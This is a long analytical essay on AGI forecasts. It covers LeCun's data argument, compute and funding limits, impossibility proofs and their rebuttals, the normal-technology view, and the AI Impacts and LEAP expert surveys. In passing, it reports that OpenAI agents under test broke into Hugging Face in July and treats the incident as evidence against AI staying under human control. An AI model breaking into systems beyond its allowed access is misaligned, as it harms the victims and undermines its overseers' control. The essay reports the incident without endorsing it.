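Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, thinks the industry has taken the wrong approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end and left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. A world model learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions, so it can plan by predicting the results of possible actions before it takes them.

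He supports this with a calculation, reported on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text about a word long. At three bytes each, they take up somewhat under 100 terabytes, which LeCun says is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second to the brain, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. That is as much data as the largest models have taken in from text, which would take a person thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

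The calculation is weaker than it looks. It counts raw data, but most of what a child sees in one second repeats what the child saw the second before, whereas text contains much of what adults have already worked out. Children born blind grow up with normal intelligence on almost none of that visual data. The companies also no longer train on text alone, and Astra can read a screen and operate a mouse. LeCun's conclusion could be true and still have little bearing on present systems.

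His broader claim, that language models lack a solid grasp of physics, cause and space, doesn't depend on the calculation. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has made a related argument, that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need to run physical simulations before they write down equations or code. But a company could add such simulations to its existing models. If that works, LeCun has identified a gap that the industry can fill without abandoning its current approach.

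LeCun has not revised his view since Astra. In his reply to Musk on 22 November, he compared self-driving cars with 17-year-olds who learn to drive in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He also said that companies have billions of hours of driving data and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users replied that a 17-year-old learner has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. The first reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why a system with far more driving experience than any person still can't cope with every road.

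He was also unmoved by the year's security incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Neither that interview nor the November post gives a date for AGI. Like Huang and Brockman, he has a commercial interest in the question, because investors in AMI are betting that language models will fall short.

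### Chips, power and money

AI companies have improved their models partly by spending much more on them. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth like that can't last long. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, the computation used grows fourfold a year and the price of computation halves every two years. A run would cost about $180 billion after five years and about $33 trillion after ten, which is roughly what the United States economy produces in a year. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth well before the money runs out, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

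Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow from 2027, partly because some of the recent gains came from a source that companies can use only once. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. This used to take up a tiny share of the computing budget, so companies could increase it enormously without spending much more overall. If the first stage of training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, for example, raising reinforcement learning tenfold adds 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase adds about 80%, and a third takes the total from 200 to 1,100. Companies can also get better answers by letting a model work on each question for longer, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model.

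The evidence so far is mixed. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) reported that companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4 without any very large jump in ability, which looks like diminishing returns. But it also reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning, longer working time per question and the other main sources of progress were all still producing gains in October 2026. That doesn't contradict Ord, who doesn't expect a slowdown until next year.

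A METR report from November poses a bigger problem for his view. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier, and that extra computing power could not explain the difference, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). If AI systems are now finding better ways to train AI, a shortage of chips matters less. Erdil, unlike Kokotajlo, doubts that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep finding improvements long enough to produce an explosion of progress.

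The financial evidence is also mixed. OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections in October, according to a TechCrunch report in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news. But when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, investors bid them up to 17% above the offer price.

Even if Ord is right, a shortage of inputs delays AGI by decades only if AGI is already some way off. Suppose half of all progress comes from extra computing power and half from better methods, and the extra computing power stops after two years. The remaining progress then takes twice as long, so AGI that was four years away at the present pace arrives in six years, and AGI that was fifteen years away arrives in 28. Someone who thinks AI will soon gain the abilities it lacks would therefore expect a shortage to add only a few years.

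### Pauses, laws and slow adoption

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training and testing in 2026 after safety incidents. The delays were short compared with the timelines under debate, and OpenAI still released Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November.

Longer pauses in AI development are possible, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to stopping for years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has published two essays titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the second sets out five things he wants AI legislation to include. OpenAI has proposed that companies publish how well their newly trained models predict text, as a shared measure of how fast the field is moving. This is a real step, because agreements to slow or pause development need a way to measure progress. In *AI #196*, thezvi lists calls from US senators for action.

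A pause also delays AGI by at most about as long as the pause lasts. To push AGI from 2032 to 2050, every company and country able to build it would have to hold back for nearly two decades. That would take an international treaty that included China and that governments kept renewing. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Kokotajlo's early dates assume that nobody slows the companies down much, so a slowdown could make him wrong about the year even if he is right about the technology.

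Slow adoption delays AGI only under some definitions. Suppose a company builds a system in 2033 that can do any office job, but employers take fifteen years to reorganise their work, settle who is liable for mistakes and learn which results they need to check. AGI arrives in 2033 if the definition covers only what machines can do, as HLMI's does, and in the late 2040s if it also requires a large effect on the economy. Under LEAP's definition, AGI arrives when the company starts to sell the system.

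There is good evidence that adoption is slow. Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网. The figure was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 16.2% across the poorer countries of the global South. These figures include casual users, so they probably overstate how much AI has changed work. In programming, where AI is strongest, a study summarised by AI Forecast Ledger found that AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers could not keep up.

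Rapid progress in some kinds of work can also have a small effect on the whole economy. Farming once made up about half of American output. Machines made it so productive that food became cheap, and farming now makes up a couple of percent, while people spend most of their money on things that improved more slowly, such as housing and medical care. If AI makes legal drafting almost free but doesn't change plumbing, plumbing will take up a larger share of spending, and total output will rise much less than the progress in drafting would suggest.

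Slow adoption of AI can delay the invention of AGI by reducing the money available for development. Customers' payments help finance the next training run, and if businesses don't find enough uses for AI, investors may stop covering the rest of the cost.

### What evidence should move the date

Sarma and colleagues say that people who expect AGI late should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, or if AI does more than half of AI research. These signs bear most directly on Erdil's position, because they would suggest that better methods can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If a robot running on a descendant of today's language models could learn the chores in an unfamiliar house in an afternoon, that would seriously weaken LeCun's case against the whole approach. A robot folding laundry at human speed, which Erdil expects within a year, would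 be much weaker evidence of the same kind.

Some evidence of this kind already exists. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates five months earlier after METR's November report. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone except the company leaders had underestimated the pace of progress. Anyone who still predicts 2045 for the same reasons they gave in 2024 should probably have moved to a somewhat earlier date by now. In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi takes the early dates seriously but thinks forecasters have moved too far in response to METR's report, and warns that the world could still look mostly normal when 2029 arrives.

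The strongest reason to expect AGI later would be a plateau in which time horizons stopped growing even as companies spent more, which would suggest that the methods had reached their limits. A plateau caused by a financial crash would be weaker evidence, since the money could come back. Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes of another "AI winter", the field's term for its long quiet periods in the past. Later estimates would also gain support if AI kept improving at mathematics and code for another ten years but still couldn't learn an ordinary job by doing it. Some people might then conclude that AGI was a confused idea all along.

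The passing of time without AGI is also evidence about when it will arrive, though weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2040. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, they should lower their chance for 2040 to 37.5%, because 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points fall before that date. The year by which they consider AGI 50% likely then moves into the 2040s. Its absence in 2029 would not show that their 20% estimate was wrong or that AGI is a century away.

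## The view that AGI will not come in our lifetimes, or is the wrong question

People often group three different views together as scepticism about AGI. Some critics argue that AGI is impossible to build, or that training machines on data can't produce it. Others expect AI to change society over several decades, as electricity did, without any one moment when AGI arrives. Still others think the term is too vague to use in forecasts or as a goal. These views don't depend on one another. Someone who compares AI to electricity can believe that OpenAI built AGI in September 2026, and someone who finds the term useless can still expect machines to do a lawyer's work.

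### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). Their earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can converse as people do, and that a machine without this ability cannot be AGI. Chatbots have since made the premise about dialogue harder to accept, though Landgrebe and Smith regard chatbots as only partial models of what people do.

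Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the general argument and answer their critics. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model, so a faster computer won't help if nobody can construct an adequate model of the process. Explicit equations can describe some systems, which they call logic systems. In a complex system, the parts depend on one another and on context, energy flows in and out, and the range of possible states keeps changing. Human intelligence comes from such a system, a living body in a society, and they think mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.

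The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics to show how these averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average fortune grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, the average fortune will be about $13,000, while a player with equal wins and losses will have about 50 cents.

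Machine learning relies on a related assumption, that later cases will come from the same distribution as the data used to train the model. This is why developers expect a model that makes few errors on its training data to make few errors later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this assumption, because people keep doing and encountering new things. In their view, a low error rate on past data therefore guarantees nothing about the future. They say the human brain can respond sensibly to a new situation without preparation, and this is what they mean by intelligence.

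Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is much stronger than their argument supports. A model can work without a guarantee. Weather forecasts are useful even though nothing guarantees that the atmosphere will behave next week as it did in the past. Peters's gamble is easy to program, so a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then they need another reason to think that no model can capture those systems.

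Matching what people can do is also different from modelling people. Aircraft engineers didn't need equations for a bird's muscles, and the definition of HLMI concerns only what machines can do, not whether they work the way people do. Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligence needs the whole system to function, since intoxication or mental illness can damage thought by disturbing only part of it. This is good evidence that human intelligence is fragile, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of intelligence.

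Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they answer two theoretical objections. One relies on the universal approximation theorems, which prove that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. According to this objection, if intelligent behavior is a function from situations to responses, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems prove only that such a network exists. Training on a limited amount of data might never find that network, and the function might change over time.

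The other objection relies on the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, but they answer that the principle is a conjecture and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. The measurement problem is a good reason not to expect a copy of someone's brain, but no AI company is trying to build one. Landgrebe and Smith also say that an exact simulation would reproduce only one path through life and couldn't predict an open environment. But people can't predict an open environment either, and a simulation that coped as well as an ordinary person would be as intelligent as that person.

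### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a narrower argument about learning from data in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a thinking machine is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can produce one in practice by learning from examples of human behavior, because the problem is computationally intractable.

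A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows explosively with its size. If a method takes n² steps, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, the same problem would take a billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, about 40,000 years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real company. Her data consist of situations paired with things people might do in them, without errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves as people do is sure to exist, and it need not be slow to run. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that with a non-negligible chance satisfies

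Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things people might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and n is the length of the situation's description. A behavior chosen at random succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. If people might do four of a hundred possible things, a random choice succeeds 4% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by ε(n), which can be very small as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

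The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behavior, the solver could run it on the examples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviors, and then test the resulting program on new examples. If that program did better than a coin toss, the perfect program would exist, and otherwise it almost certainly would not. The method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such method can exist.

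Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong in exponentially many situations. They say that learning one ability at a time would not help, because combining the abilities would also be intractable.

### The unproven assumption

The proof fails where it substitutes the puzzle's examples for human behavior. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behavior well and still fail on the puzzle. The contradiction follows only if the method can learn from any data that a fast program can generate. Human behavior is a special kind of data, in which sentences follow a grammar and chess players follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn everything,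 which computer scientists already knew. For example, a model trained on well-encrypted messages will learn nothing useful from them, but that doesn't show it couldn't learn English.

Nothing in the proof is specific to people. Guerzhoy notes that if one replaces "human behavior" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the same proof would show that no computer can learn to label them. Computers were doing this well by 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

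Repairing the proof would be difficult. It would require defining human behavior mathematically and showing that data of that kind are hard to learn from. It would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of real learning methods, which suit some data better than others, as the networks that first did well on ImageNet suited natural images. One possible repair is to argue that some human behavior may be unlearnable because people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be much easier if the data include the working on paper, and that if the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the failure is uninteresting because another person without the key would fail too.

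Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as published, but it doesn't show that learning human behavior is feasible, as he acknowledges. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof.

Most other arguments that language models can't reach human level don't come with a proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts them by the kind of limit they involve. Roger Penrose uses Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof to argue that ordinary computers can't carry out human thought. A 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues calls language models "stochastic parrots", likening them to older programs that string together common sequences of words. Such programs can't add two arbitrary whole numbers. But Guerzhoy finds that many of the arguments, including LeCun's about world models,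 depend on whether a model could learn the necessary ability from a feasible amount of data. Experiments can therefore partly test these arguments.

He also argues more generally against claims of intractability. The Earth produced human-level language by a physical process. If that takes an astronomical amount of computation, human beings are either an astronomically unlikely accident or evidence against P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture behind such claims. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that evolution didn't learn from recordings of human behavior, so learning that way could still be intractable.

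### What the results of 2026 refute

In a 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", and say that good benchmarks, with new problems that developers can't train on, will show this. Much of the essay is about flawed benchmarks, though they admit that a bad benchmark doesn't show that AI lacks an ability. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February, after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. On a newer version that includes private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, while comparable models had scored over 70% on the old one, though the new problems were also harder.

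GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games counts against this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss the result, although their essay is dated five weeks later. They could reply that the games are logic systems because they are small worlds with fixed rules. That would be a reasonable defense of their claim about open-ended environments, but it would give up their broader claim about anything absent from the training data.

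It is harder to say what the AI systems of 2026 mean for the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. The theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so successes at any one level of complexity can't refute it. But it sets a standard only slightly better than random behavior, and AI systems that hold long conversations and operate ordinary programs do far better than that. The theorem also concerns imitating people. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and companies now train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. An AI system trained this way could qualify as HLMI by outperforming people at work, without behaving like them.

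Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who works on black holes, accepts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many of the proofs OpenAI released in October are correct, but denies that they show AGI is near. He argues that the most creative part of mathematics is inventing concepts. In the nineteenth century Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. His framework transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Training improves a system's score on a measure that people supply, and Klainerman doubts that anyone could write down such a measure for discovering a new theory: "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?"

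Other mathematicians disagree. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would propose new conjectures and useful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this irresponsible. He expects major improvements in AI to need human ideas "for the foreseeable future", so he is claiming that AGI won't come soon, not that it will never come.

Even if he is right, his argument matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. LEAP's definition compares AI with skilled professionals in desk jobs, very few of whom ever invent anything like Galois theory. AI could meet that standard even if humans still made all the great conceptual discoveries, but it couldn't then meet Hassabis's standard, which requires every human cognitive ability.

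### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control and that its effects depend on how quickly people and institutions change. A normal technology can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did. They don't say that AGI will never arrive, and they expect AI to keep improving, but they think its largest effects will take decades.

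They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Products also fail in ways that tests don't reveal. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

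The following month, Kapoor and Narayanan contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*. A test explosion in 1945 showed everyone present that the bomb worked, and the bomb immediately affected the war. They argue that no equivalent event will show that a company has built AGI, and that no level of ability will suddenly transform the economy. The dispute over whether Astra was AGI fits their description.

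The best reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI could help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electricity, but an AI system like Astra can work with the software a company already has, much as a new remote employee would, and might do some of the reorganising. If AI speeds up AI research, as those who predict the earliest dates for AGI expect, the laboratories would see the effects before any hospital or law firm had to change.

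AI can also do harm before anyone adopts it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested. Customer caution, liability rules and professional licensing may slow the spread of AI through medicine, but they did not stop those agents. The break-in is a serious problem for the claim that AI will remain an ordinary tool under human control, though one incident, which people eventually contained, is not enough to refute it.

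The mathematical proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't refute the normal-technology view either, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow for fast progress in methods. Stronger evidence against it would be large gains in the output of whole professions within a year or two of AI learning to do the work. The view also leaves room for the transformation to happen within a lifetime. If it takes forty years, someone who is 30 in 2026 will see nearly all of it by age 70.

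### Is "AGI" too vague to be useful?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues went further in a 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and they describe six "traps". The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people seem to share a goal only because they use the same word. Huang and Hassabis both talk about AGI, for example, but Hassabis's standard is far stricter than the one Huang gave in March.

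A vague goal also encourages bad science, because a claim with no clear definition is hard to prove wrong, and it can make value judgments look like technical ones. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which gives little weight to raising one's own children or looking after a sick parent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that a goal can become popular because of funding and circumstance. They argue that the promise of a general system lets developers put off deciding what it is for, and that talk of AGI tends to exclude people from other fields and communities. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

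Some of this also applies to forecasts, because averaging dates from people who mean different things by AGI produces a date that may not correspond to any event. But forecasters can write an explicit definition, as LEAP does, and people who share a definition still disagree.

Forecasts under different definitions of AGI have also moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the 50% year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts on Metaculus moved earlier too. Shared enthusiasm could explain this, but if "AGI" meant nothing, it would be surprising for forecasts under such different definitions to move together.

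A general term such as AGI is also worth keeping, even though it is vague. Doctors still find "health" a useful aim, and that term is vague too. Past machines replaced particular skills, and workers could move to jobs that needed other skills. If one AI system could learn almost any job, workers might have no other jobs to move to. A list of specific goals, such as reading X-rays or drafting contracts, could miss this risk.

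Supporters of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can point to the arguments over Astra. Neither those who announced AGI nor ARC Prize, which refused to endorse the announcements, made clear what result, if any, would settle the matter.

Many decisions can be made without settling when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments instead ask how to prepare for a range of possible AI futures, as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The same approach works for individuals. A student thinking of becoming a radiologist needs to know when hospitals will let AI read scans without a doctor, and how many radiologists they will employ after that. Those questions are also hard, but she could at least tell whether a forecast was right.

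## What AI researchers say when surveyed

The people quoted so far chose to speak, and many are well known for their views on AGI. Surveys show what less vocal researchers think. Researchers have been answering them for a decade, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions, the month researchers answered, and who replied.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to open it. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50. Before the survey,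 it asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood the questions.

Each respondent gets a random subset of the questions, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, 2,778 people took part, but the date for full automation of labor is based on only 774 answers, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, although critics have taken the low counts as a sign that many people skipped questions. The most skipped question asked how many years it will take until AI can do the job of an AI researcher, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

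AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical, so the rounds are comparable. Another group ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the follow-up's data with the main series. The sample has changed once, in 2023, when AI Impacts added the other four venues. The first two rounds invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML.

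| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s | About 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI dates come from Portfolio, which also reports the full automation date from the 2024 survey. Grace and colleagues report the full automation dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They give 2060 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, a negligible difference from Portfolio's date.

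The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months", during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adding researchers from four new venues might explain part of that change. But the larger group gave much the same answers as before about the risk of human extinction, and the HLMI date moved another five years earlier in 2024, when the venues stayed the same.

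Respondents to the latest of the four rounds answered in December 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5 or Astra, and AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, 21 months later. Extending the trend of five years every fourteen months would now put the HLMI date at about 2034, but that is an extrapolation from only two drops, not a survey result. A sound forecast also shouldn't drift predictably in one direction, because a researcher who expects to say 2034 in two years' time already has good reason to say something close to 2034 today. If the date has kept falling, either the news has repeatedly surprised researchers or they adjusted too little each time.

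### Why full automation of labor gets a much later date

Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of labor shouldn't come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Researchers surveyed in 2024 nevertheless expected it 56 years later. Respondents got one question or the other at random, so the gap can't be due to the question about occupations going to people who expect slower progress.

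In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of work, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. The two forecasts are therefore ten years apart at 10% probability and 69 years apart at 50%.

Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, which could account for much of the gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and full automation. Suppose researchers thought HLMI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 if science continued. For full automation to have only a 50% chance by then, they would need to see a three-in-eight chance that a war or some other disaster would stop the research first. That is high, but not absurd over nine decades. Disruption does not explain the gap between the 10% dates, however. Few people in October 2023 can have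 thought science was likely to collapse within four years, so if disruption were the only cause, full automation should also have had nearly a 10% chance by 2027.

The order of the questions may also push the date for full automation back. Respondents have just named the job they expect machines to take last, so they can hardly give full automation an earlier date. Someone asked about "every task" may instead picture ordinary tasks and forget the ones that are hard to automate. If so, the later date for full automation is the more careful answer and the HLMI date is too early.

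But if people confuse what machines could do with what employers will let them do, the late date is partly a forecast of what employers will allow, and the HLMI date is the better guide to what AI will be able to do. The two explanations support opposite conclusions, and AI Impacts hasn't determined how much each contributes. It could learn more by asking some respondents both questions together, since anyone who noticed the contradiction would have to change one of the dates.

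Forecasts of distant dates look less settled than forecasts of nearer ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the 50% year for full automation moved 66 years earlier, while the one for HLMI moved 17 years earlier. Surgery and house wiring did not become that much easier to automate in two and a half years, so many respondents probably never had a firm view about when the last jobs would be automated, and by a date in the 2090s they may have meant little more than "a very long time".

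In 2023, the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers on HLMI differed by 17 years, as much as the HLMI date moved from 2022 to 2024. This doesn't undermine the trend, because AI Impacts uses both forms of the question each time. But if it had used only one, the 2042 date could easily have fallen in the 2030s or the 2050s.

### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel the Forecasting Research Institute set up to follow the same people over time. The institute plans to survey them monthly for three years. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the general public. The institute can check the superforecasters' skill at short-range prediction, but nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about events 25 years away.

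The panel gave its AGI dates in the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Without that assumption, the 50% date falls in the late 2050s. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and that their 50% date under the same assumption was slightly earlier, 2047.

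The LEAP experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, which is surprising for two reasons. AGI as LEAP defines it needs no body and can cost more than a person, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI. The LEAP experts also answered 16 months after the last AI Impacts respondents, following a period of fast progress.

Part of the reason may be that LEAP requires the system to be on sale and a majority of panelists to agree that it qualifies, which could add a few years, though probably not fifteen. Another possible reason is that the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may pay more attention to how hard real jobs are than people who publish machine-learning papers do. The wording may also lead panelists to think of the hardest desk job, because the institute asks about "every primarily non-physical occupation". AI Impacts respondents seem to do much the same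 with full automation. The LEAP date falls between the AI Impacts dates for HLMI and for full automation, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, and nobody has tested both wordings on the same group of people.

In other LEAP answers, the median expert predicted that AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028. The typical expert doesn't expect AI to do nearly all desk work until about twenty years after it can do those programming tasks. The AI Futures Project disagrees, and bases its early dates on the assumption that AI able to do all the programming would soon speed up everything else. Experts and superforecasters also predicted that the longest task AI could complete at that success rate would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a model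 at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

LEAP has also asked twice how important AI will be by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026 the experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, yet the median expert saw only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but many experts seem to think AI could transform society as much as farming did without first meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

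LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so the institute could compare the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These changes are modest, given that AI companies reported one advance after another during this period. Either the experts had already expected most of the progress, or they were slow to respond to it.

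### A share that people read as a probability

One of LEAP's first results also shows how easily people misread an expert survey. The institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one, and asked experts what share of LEAP panelists would say the real world most resembled each. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The report at first presented this share as a probability, and the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it as a "23% chance".

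We can't tell from an answer of 23% how likely an expert thinks rapid progress is. One expert might be certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, with 23% of panelists choosing the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. The institute changed the wording in its report after readers pointed out this ambiguity, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

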